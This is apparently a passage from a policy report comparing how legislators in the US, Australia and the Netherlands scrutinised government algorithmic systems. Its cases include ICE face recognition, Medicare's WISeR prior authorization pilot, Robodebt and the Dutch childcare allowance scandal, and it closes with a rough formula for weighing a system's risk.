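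In October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and CBP, told reporters that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods," although CBP had confirmed that its agents were using the facial recognition app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. DHS later told *The Washington Post* that it had "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on access, use and retention. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 15-year retention period and no way to opt out, though the limits may concern which officials can see the images.

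Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* makes a related criticism, that the department's own privacy analysis doesn't match ICE's claims about compliance. It argues that a serious review by the inspector general, GAO or the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would expose the mismatch. The board, an independent federal body that reviews surveillance programs, has lost most of its members and influence in Trump's second term. When a nonpartisan reviewer stops working, the opposition party's letters make up a larger share of the remaining scrutiny, and the public is more likely to see the dispute as partisan.

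Thompson also wrote a bill narrower than the ban on face recognition that other Democrats proposed in February 2026. The *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* would let officers use the app only at ports of entry, where the underlying system began. DHS would have to delete pictures and fingerprints of US citizens within 12 hours and could not share the app with other police forces. Because the bill limits where and on whom officers use the technology, a Republican worried about privacy could support it without opposing face recognition or deportations, but all six original sponsors were Democrats.

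The sharing ban was a response to a second app, Mobile Identify, which CBP had offered to state and local police until its withdrawal in December 2025. Cox reported in June 2026 that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than 1,000 local agencies to check people's immigration status. The letters had produced few facts, and the bills had not slowed the technology's spread.

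Courts can do more than letters can. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, and Minnesota brought a parallel case over immigration officers' conduct in the state, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Democrats lead all three governments, so these cases also follow party lines. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE’s Use of Mobile Fortify* describes another lawsuit, in which a civil rights group seeks records about the app. That case could reveal more than the letters did, and test results would be useful regardless of who requested them.

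No Republican in Congress appears to have joined any of these efforts or used a committee's powers to get answers. Research on divided government would predict this while the party controls both Congress and the presidency. Immigration enforcement is also one of the party's priorities, so its members may think the app's benefits justify the errors. Neither reason makes the Democrats' complaints wrong. Their complaints also had a cause besides Trump, since ICE had previously confined face recognition to ports of entry and certain criminal investigations. People expect identity checks at an airport but not while walking down a street.

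### Palantir and Anthropic as partisan cues

Most voters haven't heard of a particular government database, but they may know the company that built it. If people associate the company with one party, its name can work as a partisan cue even when they learn nothing from it about how well the system works.

Palantir has become such a cue for Democrats. In their June 2025 letter, they argued that the company's IRS contract broke the Privacy Act, which requires the government to tell the public how it routinely uses their data, and that Palantir was profiting from the administration's violations of the law. They also asked whether the company had a "red line" on human rights or legal violations, had turned down any work for the Trump administration over privacy, or had sought assurances that its staff would not face liability.

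Palantir's ties to the administration invite suspicion. Its co-founder Peter Thiel is a prominent Republican donor, several members of DOGE had worked there, and the administration appointed other former employees to senior posts, including federal chief information officer, Nextgov reported. The company denied that it was building a master database or enabling mass surveillance of Americans. It said it could not share data across agencies on its own initiative or collect data on citizens for its own purposes.

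The denial doesn't settle the matter, because the agencies decide what the software connects. A supplier can truthfully say that it isn't collecting anyone's data while its customer uses the product to combine records that used to be separate. Court records from a lawsuit in Maine show how this can happen, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). Information that ICE records about a person can reach CBP's border screening, and Palantir's role in ICE's case management, biometrics and analytics is growing.

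Palantir has supplied ICE since the Obama administration, but agencies are now trying to combine more data, and different people run them. Critics who object to the company itself should have objected about as strongly under Biden, while those who object to merging tax, immigration and police records should object to any supplier that does it, including one that Democrats like. The June 2025 letter mixes the two objections, so it is a poor guide to which one critics would still raise under a Democratic president.

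With Anthropic, the hostility came from the administration. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current AI too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of basic rights. Officials replied that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not decide how they use a tool they have bought. When Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

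Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the directive. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.

The officials' argument about control is serious and not inherently Republican. A Democratic administration might also object if a contractor set conditions on military operations. But Trump attacked the company as left-wing when he gave the order, and after that its name had a political meaning for anyone who had heard of the dispute.

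Anthropic had set the kind of limit that Democrats asked Palantir about, and the administration tried to remove the company from federal work. A supplier that wants contracts under presidents of both parties may conclude that it is safer to set no public limits. Legislators and the public would then know less about what suppliers will let agencies do.

The order also makes government AI harder to evaluate. If an agency replaces the model inside a system, tests of the old version no longer describe the one in use, and staff have to test the system again. Neither party's dispute with a supplier was about the results of such tests. Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons came closest, but they concerned what AI in general can do, not how a particular government system had performed.

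## Medicare and other cases where both parties objected

Some fights over government AI divide the parties less than those over the IRS's audit software and ICE's face recognition app did. In 2025 and again in 2026, a Republican-led House committee voted without dissent to cut off money for a Trump administration program that uses AI to help decide which treatments Medicare will pay for. But the program is still running, and when Democrats forced a Senate vote on ending it, no Republican voted with them.

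### How the Medicare pilot works

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Some members choose private plans, called Medicare Advantage. The rest have traditional Medicare, in which the government pays the bills itself.

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or the insurer won't pay. It can prevent useless or harmful procedures, but it can also delay care that patients need. Private plans use it routinely, while traditional Medicare rarely does. In KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), 69 percent of insured adults called it a burden.

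The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched the pilot in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which are used to treat chronic wounds. KFF counted about 207,500 people in the six states who received at least one of the services in the model in 2024.

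CMS has hired one technology company per state. A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and software helps check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The software can approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises a decision within about three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

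Doctors can also skip the request, treat the patient and send in the bill. The same company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid for treatment already given.

The most contested feature is how the companies are paid. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment for each refused request. CMS starts with the average cost of the service in the region, applies a discount and a percentage rate, and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and speed. In a hypothetical case where the service costs $1,000 and the discount and rate leave the company 15 percent, it would earn nothing for approving the request and $150 for refusing it, or $135 if poor quality scores reduced the payment by a tenth.

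CMS has tried to make unjustified refusals unprofitable. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. These rules work only if doctors and patients contest refusals. In the July debate in the Congressional Record (2026), Senator Ron Wyden said that patients or doctors appealed only one in ten refusals by Medicare Advantage plans in 2024, and won eight in ten of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company that refused 100 requests would lose its payment for eight and keep it for 92. It may well keep fewer, since resubmitting is easier than appealing. The share of all refusals that are wrong may be below 80 percent, because people probably appeal when their case is strong.

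### Delays, and what they prove

In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the most detailed figures, which come from an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) reports that procedures patients used to have within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals have an interest in the result, because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure.

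CMS's own letters support part of the complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages in September, and more followed in October. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona company had not sent any decision letters, and the Ohio company's online portal was a month late. CMS also questioned patterns of refusals by the Washington company.

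Most of these problems involved paperwork and preparation, and the companies blamed a rushed start. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. They also contain little evidence of how well the AI judges medical records, the function that makes this a government AI system.

CMS answers that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers or pays. CMS excludes emergencies, audits the companies and can dismiss those that make too many mistakes. It also reported early decision times of one to three days. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats objected that this figure seemed to leave out the time before a doctor receives the tracking number needed to submit a claim, and that CMS had not published comprehensive data (Rep. Suzan DelBene's office, 2026). They asked for approval rates, appeal results and the date of the first public audit.

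Some figures are available from sources other than CMS. In Texas, the company approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, compared with rates that often exceed 90 percent in Medicare Advantage, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. These figures cover one state for a short period, and Medicare Advantage plans review a different mix of treatments.

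*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes the strongest evidence on the pilot's effects, an October study in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, so the pilot very probably caused the declines, rather than a general drop in treatment. The data covered patients with all kinds of insurance, so they may understate the effect on people in traditional Medicare.

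The effect weakened between the first and second quarters, and the study couldn't determine whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful, which is the main question about the pilot. A 15 percent drop in injections could be a success or a serious harm, depending on whether those patients needed them, and each party can interpret the number as it likes until someone examines the refused cases.

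### Two votes without dissent and one on party lines

CMS announced the WISeR pilot in June 2025, days after private insurers promised the administration they would ease their own prior authorization. Democrats wrote the first letters against it, but on September 9 the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, unanimously adopted an amendment barring federal funding for WISeR or any similar model in traditional Medicare. Robert Aderholt, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on health spending, spoke in favor of the amendment, according to a January 2026 letter from Rep. Suzan DelBene's office.

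The letter, signed only by Democrats, urged leaders of both parties to keep the ban in the final spending law. Congress passed the law in February without the ban.

Meanwhile, four Democratic senators had asked GAO whether the pilot was legally a rule. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. Congress can overturn the rule by a simple majority in each chamber, without the 60 votes most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster. CMS hadn't sent the pilot to Congress. Its parent department, Health and Human Services, argued that the announcement was only guidance and left everyone's rights under Medicare unchanged.

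GAO disagreed on May 12, 2026, concluding in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) that the announcement was a rule. It reasoned that the contractors who pay Medicare claims must now follow the decisions of the technology companies, which review claims with new tools and earn money from refusals, so the change could affect which claims Medicare pays. GAO did not judge whether the pilot was good policy and said its eventual effects were unclear.

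Democrats introduced resolutions to overturn the pilot eight days later. On June 9 the Appropriations Committee voted again to cut off its funding. Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* reported that the new ban covered funds "in this Act or any other Act", and the committee warned of burdens and delays for patients and providers. Healthcare Dive reported that Lois Frankel, a Democrat, had worked on the amendment with Andy Harris, a Republican, and that Aderholt called it bipartisan.

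The resolution reached the Senate floor on July 16 and failed 46 to 50. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) shows that every Republican present voted against taking it up, while every Democrat present and both independents voted for it. The six Republican senators from pilot states, who represent Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas, all voted no. Research on private letters to agencies suggests that legislators of both parties look after their districts' interests, but in this public vote, having a pilot in their own state made no visible difference to how senators voted.

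The content of the two measures doesn't easily explain why Republicans would support the funding ban but not the resolution. The ban was broader because it covered any prior authorization model in traditional Medicare, but it would have lasted only as long as the spending law. The politics of the two votes were quite different. The committee approved the ban by voice vote in June, according to Becker's (*House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot*), so no member had to go on record against the president. The resolution required a public vote on a single Trump administration policy, and the White House had lobbied against it. Trump would probably have vetoed it anyway.

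The arguments differed too. In committee, Frankel said "I think we all agree" and talked about doctors and patients. In the Senate, Wyden called this "not a partisan issue" but also said Trump had broken a promise not to touch Medicare, and Patty Murray accused the president of lying. A Republican who disliked the pilot would also have had to vote for that description of Trump. Wilkerson (2026), in *GOP blocks effort to end Medicare test of AI prior authorization*, expected Democrats to use the vote to attack Republicans over health care, so Republicans had some reason to see it as a campaign tactic.

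Loyalty was not the only reason Republicans supported the pilot. Mike Crapo, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, pointed out that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had grown from $256 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024. KFF puts the 2019 figure at about $510 million, which would still mean a roughly twentyfold increase. However, KFF found that most of the growth came from higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't control. CMS cut the price nationwide in January 2026 and expects that to reduce spending on these products by nearly 90 percent. Most patients in the pilot need approval for something else, usually treatment for pain. Crapo's example is good evidence of a problem in Medicare, but it does little to show that this pilot was needed.

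It is also possible that House appropriators and Republican senators held different views. No Republican on the committee has had to cast a recorded vote on the resolution, so nobody has shown that the same person would support one tool and reject the other.

The 2027 spending bill containing the ban stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. They could then put the ban into the House's spending bills, but the president would have to sign the final law.

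### Face scans at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, uses cameras at many checkpoints to compare a traveler's face with the photo on their ID. Passengers may decline, but Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, has said he was warned at a Washington airport that declining would cause a long delay.

Merkley and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act in November 2023, under Biden, and again in May 2025, under Trump. The first version would have stopped the scans unless Congress expressly authorized them. The milder second version would have made an ordinary ID check the default. In July 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, pulled the bill from a scheduled committee vote after travel industry groups objected.

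Kennedy kept objecting to TSA's facial recognition after his own party took over, whereas House Republicans were silent on the IRS's AI after January 2025. One senator and a few cosponsors don't represent a whole party, but they show that legislators sometimes object to a system regardless of who runs it. TSA and ICE both belong to the Department of Homeland Security, and TSA's system and ICE's Mobile Fortify both match faces to identities. Republicans have joined Democrats in trying to restrict only TSA's system, which scans ordinary travelers.

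### License plate cameras

Police in thousands of American communities use roadside cameras that photograph every passing car. AI reads the plate and often records the car's make and color. Officers can then search for a vehicle and see where it has been. The best-known supplier, Flock Safety, lets police departments search one another's records, so a camera that one town bought to find stolen cars can help an officer in another state track a person.

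Opposition grew in 2025 after press reports that local police had searched these records for immigration officers. Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse that summer, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract soon afterward. Both cities are strongly Democratic, but councils in Republican areas have also dropped or restricted the cameras. State laws have had support from both parties too. In 2025 Virginia's Republican governor signed a bill, passed by a Democratic legislature, that bars police from keeping most scans for more than 21 days.

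The two sides often want the same restriction for different reasons. Progressive opponents tend to worry about deportations and abortion prosecutions, while conservative and libertarian opponents object to the government recording the movements of people it doesn't suspect of anything. Local politics probably helps, since most American cities elect their councils without party labels and the cameras belong to the local police, not to a president. A council can also end a system by not renewing a contract, which is far easier than passing a federal law. But most places that bought the cameras have kept them.

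### Which conditions explain agreement?

These cases suggest four conditions that might lead both parties to object: the system affects many of both parties' voters, organized groups complain in both parties' districts, the issue isn't part of an already polarized topic, and the parties can act through a spending decision. The table compares these conditions with the IRS and ICE cases.

| | Affects many voters in both parties | Organized complaints in both parties' districts | Outside a polarized topic | Spending route available | Did both parties object? |
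|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | In a House committee, not in the Senate |
| Airport face scans | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Some senators from each |
| License plate cameras | Yes | In some places | No | Yes, in local budgets | Yes, in different places |
| IRS audit software | Yes | Little sign of it | No | Yes | Not at the same time |
| Mobile Fortify | Less evenly | Mainly in Democratic areas | No | Yes | No |

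The first condition fits these cases best. All three systems that drew objections from both parties affect people with no reason to think of themselves as targets, such as retirees, air travelers and drivers. That condition isn't enough alone, because the IRS also processes returns from voters of both parties, and they didn't unite against its software. Most taxpayers never find out whether a program scored their return, while a patient waiting six weeks for an injection knows something has gone wrong.

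Organized complaint fits the WISeR case well. Wilkerson reported that the American Medical Association and many seniors' groups, including AARP, oppose the pilot, and their members live in every congressional district. It doesn't fit the airport case, where Merkley and Kennedy acted without comparable pressure from home and the best-organized industry was on the other side. Complaints may matter more for how far an objection gets than for whether a legislator makes one. WISeR's opponents won two committee votes, while the airport bill didn't get a committee vote.

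License plate cameras contradict the third condition, that the issue must lie outside polarized topics. Their link to immigration enforcement drove much of the opposition in Democratic cities, but people in Republican areas opposed them too. The condition is also hard to apply without hindsight, because whether WISeR counts as polarized depends on whether one looks at Medicare or at prior authorization. Medicare is one of the oldest subjects of party conflict in the United States, but both parties dislike prior authorization. The day before the Senate vote, Republicans and Democrats on a House committee passed a bill to restrain the use of prior authorization in private Medicare plans.

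The fourth condition does not distinguish the cases, because Congress funds ICE and the IRS every year, and a committee could bar either agency from spending money on its software. In WISeR's case, the spending route let Republicans object quietly, inside a large bill that nobody would describe as a vote on Trump.

The four conditions together don't predict the outcome. WISeR met them about equally well in June, when no Republican on the House committee dissented, and in July, when no Republican senator voted to end it. The Senate vote suggests a further condition, that members can object without appearing to rebuke their own president. This is only a hypothesis, because there are so few cases and they were chosen because their outcomes were already known. A recorded vote on the funding ban alone would test it, because Republicans who support the ban would have to do so by name while Trump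 is still in office.

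## Welfare algorithms in Australia and the Netherlands

The cases so far all come from the United States, which has two main parties and a president whom a hostile Congress can investigate, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere. Australia and the Netherlands each did serious harm with a system for catching mistaken or fraudulent benefit claims, and each later held an inquiry that questioned ministers under oath. In both countries the lower house of parliament decides who governs, so the majority that could investigate an agency is usually the one that runs it, much as under unified government in the United States.

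### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that Australia's Liberal-National Coalition government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It was AI only in a loose sense. The software did arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, but clerks no longer checked most of the results.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. The software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared each share with the income the person had reported. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy explained why this fails for people with irregular work. An example with invented figures shows the error:

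- A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13, and correctly reports no income.
- The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
- Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. At A$1,000 she would lose A$450 a fortnight.
- The software concludes that the government overpaid her by 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, and the department adds a 10 percent penalty.

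Before Robodebt, staff at Australia's Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year between welfare and tax records, and could ask employers for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove its figures, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. Its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Justice Jonathan Beach also wrote there that many documented deaths were connected to the debts.

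### Who objected, and when

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023; overview reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023) found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the program began, that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later included a statement that none was needed, and Morrison did not ask why this had changed.

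Public objections began soon after the letters went out in bulk. By January 2017 the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had explained the averaging error to the responsible minister. Labor, then in opposition, set up a Senate inquiry with the Greens' support, according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017). In June 2017 the committee recommended pausing the program, but the government refused.

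In a dissent that the Australian Senate published with the report, Coalition senators accused one campaign group of trying to score political points and quoted the department's figure that only 3.5 percent of 130,000 online debts had later fallen to zero. That figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because a debt usually fell to zero only if someone found evidence to disprove it.

They also relied on the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. In April 2017 the Ombudsman's report criticized many technical faults but concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information available. Officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of their legal advice and had a good deal of input into the report. Ministers then cited the report against every critic, including opposition politicians. The Ombudsman had no party interest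 in defending the program, but depended on the agency for evidence.

Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled five times in 2017, first in March, that the averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. The department corrected the individual debts but otherwise ignored the decisions. Like American legislators' private letters to agencies, the rulings could help one person while leaving the wider problem hidden.

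Lawsuits finally stopped the program. In 2019 government lawyers advised that the department had no legal basis for the debt of one claimant, Masterton, so the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, also sued. In September the solicitor-general advised that an average could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income, and in November the government abandoned the method. In May 2020, facing certain defeat in a class action, it promised refunds.

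The Coalition government therefore kept its program through nearly three years of opposition complaints and ended it only after the courts left it little choice.

### Why the full inquiry waited until 2022

The government still refused to disclose what ministers had known. A second Senate inquiry, which began in December 2019, asked for the legal advice, and ministers claimed public interest immunity, the Australian counterpart of executive privilege. The Senate repeatedly rejected these claims but could not make ministers comply, according to the Australian Senate's history of the inquiry. Extracts in barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) show that the withheld documents included the February 2015 briefing to Morrison, who was prime minister by the time of the inquiry.

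In May 2022, shortly before a federal election, the committee's final report, the Australian Senate's *Accountability and justice* (2022), recommended a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Government senators dissented again. The Senate could not create a royal commission itself because the government appoints them. Labor made it a "key election commitment", in the words of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and appointed the commission in August after winning. A re-elected Coalition might eventually have appointed one, but in practice the inquiry had to wait for a change of government.

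Evidence that emerged later increased the compensation available to victims. When Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the system was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, almost five times the original sum.

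The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to combine the two settlements with all the canceled debts, including about A$1 billion that the government never collected. Without that A$1 billion, refunds and settlements total about A$1.4 billion, for a program that was part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion.

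Labor had an obvious interest in an inquiry into its opponents. But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that hostile rhetoric about welfare was not "confined to one side of politics". Her recommendations would also constrain Labor governments. She wanted agencies to let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and she wanted the tribunal to publish important benefit rulings.

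### How nationality entered the Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, and the government promised tougher checks. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the tax administration then received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recover the money each year by reducing wrong payments. This gave it a financial incentive to find errors, as the companies in the American Medicare pilot had.

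Software flagged applications as suspect using a risk model with several dozen indicators, trained on past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. Such a model typically gives higher scores to new applications that resemble the incorrect ones. Staff then reviewed the flagged applications by hand and could demand more documents.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model had discriminated at least from March 2016 to October 2018. Such a model can also reinforce old suspicions. If staff had previously checked foreigners more closely, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have learned to select more foreigners for checks.

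Nationality also affected fraud checks outside the model. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax office admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

The software selected which parents to check, but the worst harm came from how officials then treated them. Under an "all or nothing" approach, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a parent the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of the childcare bill could owe the full €10,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents at childcare organizations under suspicion, without investigating each parent.

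The known number of victims grew as inquiries went on. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families in one case. By 2024 tens of thousands of parents were known to have been accused of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The government set compensation at a minimum of €30,000 per household, according to Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*.

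### Omtzigt, Leijten and the fall of the cabinet

For years the Dutch system had few critics in power. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. After the Ombudsman's report, a member of parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily. The responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, replied that there was no evidence of it, an answer he later called idiotic.

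Two members of the House, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers together. Omtzigt belonged to the Christian Democrats, one of the four governing parties, and Leijten to the opposition Socialist Party. Journalists published documents that ministers had not provided. In October 2020 a question from Omtzigt led by chance to the disclosure of a memo that officials had suggested leaving out of the files, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021). It was almost certainly the March 2017 memo in which a senior specialist in the benefits department had admitted errors and argued for compensation.

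The Dutch House had already forced a halt to collections, which the Australian Senate could not do. In the summer of 2019 Menno Snel, then the state secretary in charge, let the tax administration keep forcibly collecting money from parents in similar cases. It stopped in early November because the House insisted, and Snel resigned the next month.

In July 2020 the House set up an inquiry committee of eight members, including Leijten, from both governing and opposition parties. A Christian Democrat chaired it. The committee questioned ministers under oath in November and reported in December. The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021. At the debate four days later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte faced criticism from across the political spectrum, as DutchNews.nl's *Mark Rutte attacked on all sides in childcare benefit scandal debate* (2021) reported.

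The resignation did limited damage to the governing parties. An election was already due in March, Rutte's party won it, and the same four parties formed the next cabinet. The inquiry had left out risk profiles that used nationality, so the cabinet resigned over debt collection and its failure to heed warnings, and hardly at all over the algorithm. In February 2021 the House backed a Socialist Party motion for a wider inquiry that would consider institutional racism.

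In June 2021 Bill Shorten, a senior Labor politician, complained that Morrison had not sanctioned a single minister, while the entire Dutch government had resigned (Shorten, 2021).

### Why the Netherlands investigated sooner

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale program began | September 2016 | 2013 |
| Prominent public warning | January 2017 | August 2017 |
| Forced collection or averaging stopped | November 2019 | November 2019 |
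| Inquiry with sworn testimony from ministers began | August 2022 | July 2020 |
| From warning to stop | 34 months | 27 months |
| From stop to inquiry | 33 months | 8 months |

The harm lasted about six years in the Netherlands and a little over three in Australia. The time between the first prominent warning and the stop was similar in both countries, though the comparison is rough because the Dutch warning covered only one group of parents. The countries differed clearly in how soon an inquiry with full powers followed.

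Coalition government may be part of the reason. The officials Omtzigt embarrassed most, Wiebes of Rutte's liberal-conservative VVD and Snel of the centrist D66, came from other governing parties. Still, Omtzigt's own party, the Christian Democrats, held the finance ministry from 2017, so the scandal could also damage it. Australia's Liberals and Nationals also govern together, but they are long-standing allies who usually campaign as one side, so a Coalition senator who attacked Robodebt would have hurt both parties. The Dutch House could also create its own inquiry, while the Australian Senate needed the government to appoint a royal commission.

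Lower polarization probably made it easier for Omtzigt and Leijten to work together, but it doesn't explain why the harm lasted so long. Dutch parties broadly agreed on being tough on fraud, and parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause. Lodewijk Asscher, social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, belonged to the Labour Party, which was in opposition when the cabinet fell. The 2024 inquiry blamed members of parliament and the press for creating hype about fraud. With so much agreement, few politicians had a reason to look for victims. Australia's Labor Party attacked Robodebt within months of its full launch, but the government could dismiss this as politics.

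Evidence on European public opinion is too limited to help much. The German experiment on AI in public policy did not name a governing party, and few comparable studies cover several countries.

Another difference is that the courts ended the Australian program but protected the Dutch one for years. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Governing politicians resisted inquiry in both countries, which have neither American parties nor a president, so the pattern isn't purely American.

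The influence of individual legislators is the hardest factor to judge. Without Omtzigt, the Dutch inquiry might have come years later, and oversight that depends on one unusually stubborn member of a governing party is unreliable. Pressing for scrutiny can also harm that member's standing in the party. Omtzigt left the Christian Democrats in 2021 after describing hostile treatment by party colleagues.

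## Comparing scrutiny with risk

If scrutiny depends on a few stubborn legislators, it will catch some dangerous systems and miss others. Identifying those it misses requires a measure of danger that doesn't depend on who complains. Nobody has such a measure for American government AI, although agencies could supply most of the figures needed to create one.

### Four parts of risk

The harm a system does depends on how many people it reaches, how often it makes mistakes, how many of those mistakes someone corrects in time, and how bad the rest are. As a rough formula:

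expected harm = people reached × error rate × share of errors left uncorrected × harm per error

Suppose, with invented figures, that a face recognition app scans 100,000 people a year and misidentifies 1 percent of them, and that nobody can contest the result on the street. The app makes 1,000 uncorrected errors a year. Suppose also that a benefits program checks 5 million claims a year and wrongly flags 2 percent, and that staff fix 30 percent of those mistakes before the claimant loses money. The program makes 70,000 uncorrected errors a year. The app does more harm overall only if one misidentification is more than 70 times as bad as one lost payment.

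Some people would say it is, since a misidentification can end in detention. That is a value judgment, but the other three parts of the formula are facts an agency could count. OMB asks agencies for almost none of them in its reporting rules for the 2025 AI use case inventory.

| Part of the risk | What an agency must report |
|---|---|
| People reached | Nothing |
| Error rate | Whether it tested the system before deployment, but not the result |
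| Errors left uncorrected | Whether people can appeal, but not how often they do or how often they win |
| Harm per error | A description of potential impacts, in its own words |

Agencies have to answer the last three only for high-impact uses in full operation, and an answer can contain very little. On monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, reads "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the entry gives no results or error rate, and ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates.

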